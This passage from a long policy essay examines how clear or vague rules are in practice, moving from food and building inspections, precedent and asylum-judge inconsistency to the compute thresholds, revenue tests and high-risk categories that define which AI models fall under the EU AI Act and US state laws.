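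Because Ho assigned inspectors at random, this is better evidence for the Braithwaites' faith in discussion than their own comparison of two countries. It doesn't show that broad standards work better than precise ones, since, as Ho and Elias explain, the county also wrote more specific guidance for common violations that inspectors had scored inconsistently, and trained them to use it. Even then, inspectors differed substantially. They agreed more about critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness, than about minor ones.

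Inspectors in King County disagreed about something in 60% of joint inspections, which is not obviously worse than the Australian results. If two Australian raters had an 88% chance of agreeing on each of 31 standards, and agreement on one standard was independent of agreement on the others, they would disagree about at least one standard in 98% of homes.

Publishing inspection results can also change how officials apply a code. After King County began posting ratings at restaurants, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but a separate team of observers found no appreciable change in how safely restaurants handled food. Inspectors had probably become more reluctant to record violations that would damage a restaurant's public rating. That reluctance could make citations more uniform but less accurate.

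Ho's earlier article *Fudging the nudge* (2012) found that simpler criteria may improve restaurant inspections. It connects this finding with complaints about inspections of mines and nuclear plants, both of which involve many possible violations. Ho cites a study of forty nuclear inspectors in which the share of violations each inspector detected ranged from under 10% to over 60%. But deleting most of a nuclear plant's safety rules wouldn't make it safe, so simplification has limits where many separate things can go wrong.

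### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried broad goals on a much larger scale, with disastrous results. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the country replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that came into force on January 1, 1993. A performance-based code requires a wall to keep water out and lets the builder decide how, whereas a prescriptive rule might specify the wall's materials. The government hoped the change would encourage innovation and make building more efficient.

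New Zealand's old rules had become so complex that inspectors chose which provisions to enforce, much as American nursing home inspectors did, according to research by Peter May that the UK government review cites. The Braithwaites' findings seem to support the kind of reform that New Zealand made.

Soon after the change, new homes began to leak and rot. The NZ Herald attributes this largely to untreated timber frames and to new types of cladding, which other countries had approved but did badly in New Zealand's wet climate. Many builders did not know how to install the new materials, and local councils supervised them poorly. Mosley, a former local government manager, also blames political pressure to reduce construction costs. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the liability at NZ$11.3 billion (cited in Zuccollo and Hensen, *Weathertight buildings*, 2012).

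An article in Building Today, a trade magazine, defends the code on the ground that no leaky building complied with it. This is correct in a sense, since the code requires walls to keep water out and the walls of these buildings did not. But councils have to approve a building before it has stood through years of rain. An official assessing a new type of cladding must predict how it will perform, and two competent officials can easily disagree. By contrast, a nursing home inspector who wants to know whether residents like their lunch can ask them that afternoon.

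Muchmore's *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* separates uncertainty about what the law means from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them. New Zealand's officials knew what the code required, but not whether a particular wall would meet it. Officials cannot settle that question by discussion if none of them has seen the cladding in use. A rule that allowed only materials with a long record of local use would have been easier to apply, but it would have excluded some good new ones.

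The code did include "acceptable solutions", specific designs that builders could copy. These resemble the worked examples in Braithwaite's plan for tax law, but they covered little. Building Today notes that the original ones for outside walls covered three types of cladding only nominally and did not effectively cover windows. The code's drafters expected architects to work out everything else from the general goals.

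New Zealand also had no good way to learn from early failures. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes how local authorities applied the code separately and had weak arrangements for reporting failures. No one was clearly responsible for identifying and analyzing them. One council could therefore keep approving a cladding that had already leaked in another's area.

Under Braithwaite's theory, principles appear to suit construction because it is complex, changing and lucrative. A defender can answer that New Zealand lacked the shared understanding that principles depend on. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that people had too little shared understanding. A fair test would measure how much builders and officials agreed about sample cases before the new code took effect, then check whether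 that agreement predicted the results.

The type of harm also matters. The UK review describes an argument by the legal economist Steven Shavell that penalties imposed after harm occurs deter people too little when a failure could cost more than they own, as with contaminated food. Regulators may then have to ban dangerous acts in advance, even if that also bans some harmless ones. An inspector can give a nursing home a month to improve its meals and then check again, but a council that has approved a thousand houses with the wrong cladding may not discover the mistake until the frames have rotted.

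## How courts, regulators and precedent settle unclear rules

A court or regulator can make an unclear rule determinate without rewriting it if its decisions bind everyone who applies the rule. If a court decides that "No vehicles in the park" covers electric scooters, and every park keeper has to follow that decision, the rule then has only one correct result for scooters. New Zealand's councils kept approving bad cladding partly because, when one council discovered a problem, nobody could issue a decision that bound the others.

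### Final decisions that can still be wrong

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compared courts to the official scorer of a game. Players without a scorer can apply the scoring rule themselves, but they may never settle their disputes. An official scorer's rulings are final. If the scorer doesn't see the ball cross the goal line, there is no goal, but the crowd can still correctly say that the scorer made a mistake.

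Hart described a game of "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that a goal is whatever the scorer says. The scorer could never be wrong, and the players wouldn't know what to aim for. Some skeptics describe law this way because a supreme court's decisions stand whether or not they are right. Hart replied that judges are like ordinary scorers, who try to apply a rule that the players can also use.

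This reply allows that judges have choices. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart thought courts "perform a rule-producing function" at the margins of rules. In a 1956 essay, which Shaw discusses in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart had already placed discretion between making an arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule.

Officials who follow a final ruling will agree with one another whether or not the rule was determinate beforehand. If it was determinate, the ruling can be wrong, and officials who follow it will then be mistaken too. If it was underdeterminate, a judge who picks one of the permitted results makes no mistake, and later officials can no longer pick the others. Capps would say instead that the judge found an answer that was already there.

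### From guidance to settled precedent

Suppose a health code requires "adequate spacing" between raw meat and salad, and restaurants start using plastic dividers instead of leaving a gap. The table shows how officials might gradually settle whether a divider counts as spacing.

| Step | What happens | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The health department tells inspectors that a 30 cm gap is enough. | Kitchens with that gap pass. | Smaller gaps and dividers |
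| Advance ruling | The department tells a café in writing that its divider complies. | The café can use its divider. | Other restaurants' dividers |
| First decision | A hearing officer upholds a fine against a diner with the same divider. | The diner has to pay, unless it appeals. | Whether other hearing officers will agree |
| Appeal | A court cancels the fine, because a divider that stops drips and contact is "spacing". | All hearing officers must accept such dividers. | Whether lids and plastic wrap count too |
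| Settled precedent | Later rulings accept lids and reject loose wrap. | Inspectors and owners know the answer for common barriers. | New kinds of packaging |

The steps differ mainly in who has to follow them. Guidance helps inspectors agree with one another, but a court may read the code differently. An advance ruling usually protects only the business that asked for it before acting. Until the appeal, the café and the diner have the same divider, but only the diner has to pay a fine. The court's decision has a much wider effect because lower tribunals must follow it. But if two appeal courts disagree, officials need a priority rule to know which decision counts.

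Even then, people can disagree about how widely the court's reasoning applies. *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, gives the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman became ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that she could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The decision might have applied only to ginger beer, to all drinks, to food and drink, or to every manufactured product.

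Later courts read the decision widely. Sales, drawing on the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg, says they did so because it met a social need to protect consumers and matched a common belief that careless manufacturers should pay for the harm they cause. When a precedent conflicts with such beliefs, judges tend to confine it to facts like those of the original case. A wide reading settles more cases, but it settles some of them badly because their facts are further from those the first court considered. A precedent can therefore be over-inclusive, just as a written rule can.

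Shared training can make decisions consistent even without binding precedents. Sales cites an account of international arbitration in which vague norms such as good faith produce fairly predictable results because arbitrators have similar backgrounds.

### Inconsistent judges in American asylum cases

Courts can settle an unclear rule only if enough disputes raising its open questions reach them. They must publish their reasons, or other officials will not know what to follow. A higher body must correct judges who decide similar cases differently. Both the judges and that body must be independent of the parties, so that their decisions reflect the law and not one side's wishes.

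American asylum cases show what can happen when some of these conditions are missing. An applicant must have a "well-founded fear" of persecution, which leaves a lot to judgment. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, examined decisions at four levels:

- 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, who consider many of the claims first
- 140,000 by 225 immigration judges
- 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews those judges' decisions
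- 4,215 by the federal appeals courts

Immigration courts assign cases without regard to their merits, so judges in the same court should receive similar cases on average. The researchers made the cases more comparable by looking at applicants of a single nationality. The table covers judges who decided at least 50 such cases between January 2000 and August 2004. A judge counts as "far from average" if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the court's average, which in Miami means below 15% or above 45%.

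| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Court average | Judges far from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% | 50% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% | 45% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% | 28% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% | 14% |

The last column makes New York look more consistent than it was. The average grant rate there was 67%, so a judge would have had to grant more than 100% of claims to count as far above average.

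Luck in the assignment of cases cannot explain these gaps. The two Los Angeles judges with the most extreme grant rates decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases. If all the judges there had applied the same standard, a judge with that many cases would have granted between about 27% and 45% of them nineteen times out of twenty.

Judges with unusually high or low grant rates have not necessarily misapplied the law. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that a judge with an unusually high grant rate might be the fairest in the court. But they found that judges' backgrounds mattered. Judges who had never worked for the agencies that enforce immigration law granted 48% of claims, while those who had worked for them for eleven years or more granted 31%.

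The Board could have reduced these differences, because immigration judges across the country must follow its precedents. But in 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft made single-member decisions the norm to clear a backlog. The Board also began to uphold asylum decisions without giving reasons. Ashcroft cut its membership from 23 positions to 11, and according to Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, he removed the members who disagreed with him most.

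Three-member panels decided about 9,000 asylum appeals in 1998 but only 1,100 in 2005, when single members decided about 16,000. Applicants' success rate before the Board fell from 37% in 2001 to 11% in 2005. A change in the mix of cases might explain some of the fall, but the rate dropped both for applicants with lawyers and for those without, and in the first year it dropped for all fifteen nationalities tracked. A decision without reasons still ends the dispute, but it gives other judges no reasoning to follow in later cases.

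More of the losing parties then turned to the federal appeals courts, where appeals from the Board rose from 200 a month in February 2002 to over 1,000 a month by April 2004. These courts were inconsistent too. In 2004 and 2005, the court covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin sent 36% of asylum cases back to the Board, while the one covering Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas sent back 2%. The Supreme Court could have settled such differences, but it decides very few asylum cases.

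*Refugee Roulette* does not establish that weaker review caused the differences between immigration judges. It combines the judges' decisions from before and after 2002, and the Board kept no statistics on how individual members voted. Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* treats the differences as a familiar problem in agency decisions, so their causes may not be specific to asylum.

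The gaps have persisted. TRAC, a research organization that analyzes immigration court records, reports that New York judges' denial rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6% in 2007. In San Francisco, grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% over the six years to August 2025 (TRAC, 2025). These ranges are a rougher measure than the table above, because they combine all nationalities and each depends only on the judges with the highest and lowest rates. Still, they suggest that a steady flow of cases is not enough to make judges consistent, since immigration courts made more than 14,000 asylum decisions in June 2026 alone (TRAC, 2026).

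Immigration judges also lack independence from one of the parties, because they work for the Justice Department and the government argues against the applicant. NPR's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026) reports that the Trump administration fired nearly 100 of them in 2025. The fired judges had approved about 46% of claims, compared with 15% for those who stayed and 6% for new hires, according to a New York Times analysis summarized in The New Republic's *Asylum Rates Plummet Thanks to Secret Orders From Trump Officials*. The administration defends the firings by saying that judges had been too lenient under President Biden.

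The national asylum grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, though TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) notes that the decline began under Biden. Two applicants with the same evidence could therefore have had very different chances depending on the year as well as the judge.

Firing the judges who grant asylum most often, or those who grant it least often, makes the remaining judges' decisions more alike, even if the fired judges were right about the law. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* recounts that the law professor Stephen Legomsky feared politicians would respond to inconsistency with such firings and severely damage judges' independence. Agreement that comes from fear of losing a job is no better evidence that a rule is determinate than agreement among inspectors who all distrust food carts. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues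 instead recommended better training and more independent appeals, and did not favor quotas for grants.

### Why disputes in court are not typical

Parties tend to settle when the law is clear, so court records are a poor guide to how often it is unclear. In 1984 the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein offered a model of why close disputes go to trial. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) sets out that model and the evidence for it.

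Suppose a customer sues a restaurant for $100,000 over a fall on a wet floor. The model places every such dispute on a line according to how careless the restaurant was, and the restaurant is liable beyond a fixed point. Both sides know where that point is, but each estimates the restaurant's carelessness with some error. They go to trial if

Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

Pₚ and P_d are the customer's and the restaurant's estimates of the chance that the customer will win, C is the two sides' total cost of a trial, S is their total cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If a trial costs $30,000, a settlement costs $10,000 and $100,000 is at stake, the right-hand side is 20,000 / 100,000, or 20 percentage points.

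If the customer thinks the restaurant was just careless enough to be liable, they see a 50% chance of winning. If the restaurant's estimate of its own carelessness is one standard deviation lower, it puts the customer's chance at 16%. The 34-point gap is more than 20 points, so they go to trial.

Now suppose the restaurant was obviously careful. The customer's estimate is two standard deviations below the point of liability, and the restaurant's is three. They disagree as much as before about how careless the restaurant was, but the customer puts the chance of winning at 2.2% and the restaurant puts it at 0.1%. The gap is only about two percentage points, so they settle.

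Close cases therefore reach trial more often than clear ones. In this model, the rule is perfectly determinate and cases are close only because the facts are uncertain, so a hard-fought trial may be weak evidence that the rule is unclear.

Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials if both sides had the same amount at stake and could predict results accurately. Nearly all studies find a different figure, though Klerman and Lee point out that most could not test the prediction properly. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99% of American cases settle. A better estimate is two-thirds, and in other countries the rate is often 20% or lower, so settlement removes fewer of the clear cases than they thought.

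Clear cases can also go to trial when one side knows more than the other. A surgeon who knows that an operation went wrong has a reason to settle, while one who did nothing wrong may prefer to fight. Klerman and Lee describe a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello in which experts reviewed malpractice claim files. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. The pattern was reversed in a study of thirteenth-century prosecutions, where juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties had fought and 37% in cases they had tried to settle.

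Disputes in court are rarely a random sample of all disputes. One exception is a study of New York City lawsuits, which found almost no difference between settled and tried cases. Court disputes probably overstate how unclear a rule is when both sides have similar information, but the bias may be different when one side knows much more.

### The costs of settling rules case by case

A court usually decides what a vague rule means after someone has acted on a different reading. The diner bought its divider before any court had considered dividers, and Citigroup made its bond trades before Britain's financial regulator decided that they breached its principles. Guidance and advance rulings reduce this unfairness, but only for questions that someone raises in time.

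Precedents also accumulate slowly. Sales notes that courts consider only the disputes and evidence that the parties bring, while a legislature can investigate a whole subject. A settlement creates no precedent, so a company that fears an unfavorable ruling can pay to avoid one.

Courts can clear a backlog of unclear questions about a rule only if they settle them faster than new ones arise. Suppose a rule has 20 open questions and courts settle four a year. If one new question arises each year, the backlog shrinks by three a year and disappears in about seven years. If the activity changes fast enough to raise six new questions a year, the backlog grows by two a year. A body that ruled on AI capability thresholds could easily fall behind in this way, since developers release new models every few months.

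Changes in an activity can also make old precedents unsuitable. A ruling that accepted plastic dividers might be a poor guide to a refrigerator that moves food around automatically. Sales quotes Lord Reid, a leading British judge, who said in 1972 that people want the law to be certain but also want it to be just and move with the times. Reid thought judges should not follow precedent rigidly. But he warned that judges who claim to follow it while drawing fine distinctions produce "the worst of both worlds", because the old ruling survives and nobody can be sure when it applies. The UK Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. Doing so avoids this problem but upsets the plans of anyone who relied on them.

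Sales argues that flexibility can sometimes make law more predictable. Most people have never read a precedent about negligence, but they can guess what "reasonable" care means from ordinary standards of behavior. If judges keep the law in line with those standards, people's guesses will usually be right. This argument is convincing for driving or selling food, where the standards are old and widely shared, but people who take up a new activity may have no shared idea of what reasonable care is.

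## Rules that decide which AI models and systems are covered

An AI safety law must first specify who has to obey it. Some laws do this by setting a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, which is the closest AI regulation comes to a speed limit. The European Union also classifies AI systems by their intended use, but many real systems have been hard to place in those categories.

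### Compute and revenue lines

Compute thresholds are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks competently, like the models behind chatbots. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

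The Act gives no number for what makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which came from academic and nonprofit researchers, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

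California and New York have set a higher compute threshold and added a revenue test. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), so its duties can begin before the model is finished. Only developers with annual revenues over $500 million have to publish a safety framework, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures.

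| Law | Compute line | Further test | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (guidelines only) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the result | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Since January 2026 |
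| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | From January 1, 2027 |

Revenue is easy to check for most companies, though people can disagree about what to count. Suppose a developer sells $600 million of access to its model through a cloud company, which keeps $150 million. The developer exceeds the threshold if it counts the full $600 million, but not if it counts only the $450 million it receives. Accounting standards usually settle which method is right. A larger weakness is that revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A well-funded start-up with no customers could train the world's most capable model and avoid the heavier duties.

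### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

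The formula suits large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A model that uses only a quarter of its parameters on each token needs about a quarter as much compute as a dense model of the same size.

The other common method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The guidelines give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An assumed share of 50% gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the general-purpose threshold. A share of 40% would give 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below it.

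The formula can also leave a model very close to a line. A dense model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, uses

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 4% below the EU's line for systemic risk. Suppose some of the training text was synthetic, meaning the developer had an AI model write it. Writing a token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so a model of the same size could write 1.25 trillion tokens with 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that compute counts, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁵ and the model is over the line.

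The Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the total. The guidelines add that developers must count the compute used to generate text they later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers need not count synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. The table shows how this and the Commission's other exclusions would affect the borderline model.

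| How the developer spent a further 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Does it count? | Total | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data | Yes | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Fine-tuning the model after the main training run | Yes | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | No | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| A failed data-generation experiment whose results it discarded | No | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

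These instructions settle most questions about what to count, but leave some doubt between the first row and the last. A developer that keeps one sample in a thousand has to count the whole batch, but if it keeps none, it can call the batch a failed experiment and leave it out. California's law leaves a larger gap. It counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention generating training data. A developer that uses 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 0.5 × 10²⁵ to generate data could reasonably argue that it is below California's threshold.

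The guidelines also allow for error. A provider may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If the true amount is T and the estimate is E, any estimate is acceptable as long as

0.7 × E ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × E

Two careful providers could therefore report figures on opposite sides of 10²⁵ whenever the true amount is between 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. For a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵, one might report 9.5 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Act's presumption applies to this model because it depends on the actual amount, but a provider can conclude otherwise without breaching the guidelines. Outside that range, every acceptable estimate gives the same result. A developer whose models grow several times larger with each generation will rarely have one within the range.

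### Models that someone modifies later

Developers keep training a model after its main run, and other companies adapt it for their own purposes. The guidelines count everything the original provider does after the start of the main run as work on the same model, so its compute keeps accumulating and can exceed the threshold months after the model's release.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, or more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

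If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modification that took 10²⁵ FLOP would make the company a provider if the original figure was secret, but not if it was public, even though the modified models would be identical.

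*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, objects that a third is far too much. It reports that institutions have fine-tuned openly available models and quickly changed their abilities in important ways, using modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so later. Because the fraction is only indicative, one official could apply the underlying test of significance when a small modification produces a large change, while another might keep to the number. They would then disagree as people did about the guide dog.

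### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Two engineers with the same records will usually agree on how much compute was used to train a model, so the measure is reliable. Its validity is weaker, because compute is a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for the harm it might cause.

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its examples show why. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, falls below the compute threshold for general-purpose models, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission would not consider a model that only transcribes speech general-purpose, even if training it took 10²⁴ FLOP.

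A model's capability is an equally imprecise guide to the harm it could cause. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs on a monitored service and anyone can download the other.

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all this and still defend them as a first filter. The Commission favors compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which even a small company can calculate. Developers also plan their compute in advance, so they can tell a regulator about a model before there is anything to test. In the EU, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

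A filter's mistakes matter less if someone can correct them afterwards. A provider above the EU's threshold can argue that its model is exceptionally not among the most advanced, though it can't cite its safeguards as evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The threshold precisely determines who has to report, but whether a model stays covered can depend on a much vaguer standard. California's law has no similar procedure for excusing a harmless model above 10²⁶ or adding a dangerous one below it, so it depends more on the threshold being right.

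Efficiency gains are a serious problem for any fixed compute threshold. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ the year after, when a developer could reach it without notifying anyone. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect because the guidelines don't require the developer to count the compute that trained the larger model.

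A model can also do more with the same training compute if it uses more compute to answer a question. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and can recognize a correct solution, fifty independent attempts raise its chance of success to about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

A defender of compute thresholds can reply that the largest training runs will probably still produce new dangerous abilities first. Regulators could then use a compute threshold to spot the first such model, even if they missed later ones trained with less compute. This is a reasonable defense of the threshold as a warning system, but it is less convincing for a rule that decides which models need safeguards, since models with the same abilities can do as much damage regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

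### Whether to move the line

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the lower threshold as 10²³ that month.

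Critics who agree that the 10²⁵ threshold is outdated can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it, depending on what they think it is for. The Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models, and the guidelines confirm that this is not a fixed level of ability. As the best models improve, a threshold meant to single them out has to rise, or it will cover too many others. But if the aim is to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

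The compute threshold is also much more precise than the duties it triggers, such as reducing systemic risks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this combination for the most capable AI. It proposes starting mainly with broad principles under close supervision, then writing more specific rules as regulators learn. It assumes, among other things, that the developers concerned can cope with legal uncertainty. That is plausible for companies that can pay for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but other parts of the AI Act apply vague terms to much smaller firms.

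### High-risk uses

Whether a system is "high-risk" under the AI Act depends on what it is for, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A system can qualify if it is a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify if its provider intends it for a use on the Act's list, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A system's use is more closely related to the harm lawmakers want to prevent than its training compute is, but it is harder to identify.

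An early study suggested that many AI systems are hard to classify by risk under the EU's AI Act. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, applied the drafts then in negotiation to 106 systems that companies were using or planning (*AI Act*, 2023; sample size from the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, 2024). It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not tell which the other 40% were, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Areas with unclear cases included critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

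The 40% figure doesn't measure the final law, because the study came before Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they do only minor work. The appliedAI Institute also acknowledges that some cases were unclear because it had too little information. More facts would have settled those cases without any change to the rule. The study also did not report how often two people classified the same system differently, so it is only indirect evidence about consistency.

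In 2026, a larger study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, examined 628 German start-ups with 2,451 uses of AI between them. A language model classified each use from public descriptions, and lawyers reviewed the results. The study could not classify 69 start-ups, or 11%. It classified 25% of the other 559 as high-risk, well above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission had predicted in 2021.

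The fall from 40% to 11% is not good evidence that the law became clearer. The later study covered different companies and recorded only each company's riskiest use, so a start-up with one clearly high-risk product counted as classified even if it was unclear how to classify its other products. Recording only the riskiest use also makes the 25% hard to compare with the Commission's prediction, which was about applications, not companies.

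People inside companies struggle with the categories too. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online tool that turned the Act into a series of questions. Eleven used it under observation, each with a real AI project of their own, and the other 67 used it alone. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions and the Act's scope, and clear explanations and practical examples helped. Schnitzer and colleagues contrast the Act with the EU's rules for classifying medical devices, which are relatively well established because they build on decades of practice. The study focused on what help people needed, so it doesn't show whether they would have classified the same system the same way.

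### Guidance and new dates

The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidance on the high-risk category (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). It published a draft on May 19. The draft's recruitment examples, which Mayer Brown summarizes, distinguish finely between similar tools.

| Recruitment tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
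| Writes a job description from qualifications that a person has chosen | Can be exempt |
| Generates the required qualifications itself | Yes |
| Ranks applicants, and its scores are the main basis for the decision | Yes |
| Finds discriminatory wording in a job advertisement | No |

These examples give companies and officials shared cases to reason from, as the British financial regulator's case studies on treating customers fairly do. But they also introduce new words whose meaning is somewhat uncertain. If a manager reads a tool's scores and then interviews every applicant, two officials could disagree about whether the scores are still the "primary" input.

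Whether an AI system counts as high-risk can depend on how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Two companies could therefore sell the same software and have different duties because they describe it differently. This follows from defining risk by purpose, but it means an official has to read all of a company's material and judge whether it is consistent.

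The provider makes the first assessment itself, and the guidelines are not binding. The Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

The Digital Omnibus changed the timetable for the high-risk category and also narrowed the term "safety component". A function that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically makes a system high-risk, as long as its failure would not endanger health or safety. Software that adjusts a building's ventilation to save energy might qualify for this exclusion, but an official would have to decide whether a fault could let dangerous fumes build up in the building's garage.

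The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that the new dates do not depend on the standards being finished, so companies may have to comply with the Act's broad wording before the detailed requirements are settled.

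## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies use capability thresholds to decide whether a new model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. A compute threshold can establish that a developer has duties, but it can't settle that question. The companies write the capability thresholds themselves, and these are mostly standards in Kaplow's sense.

### The current thresholds

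OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

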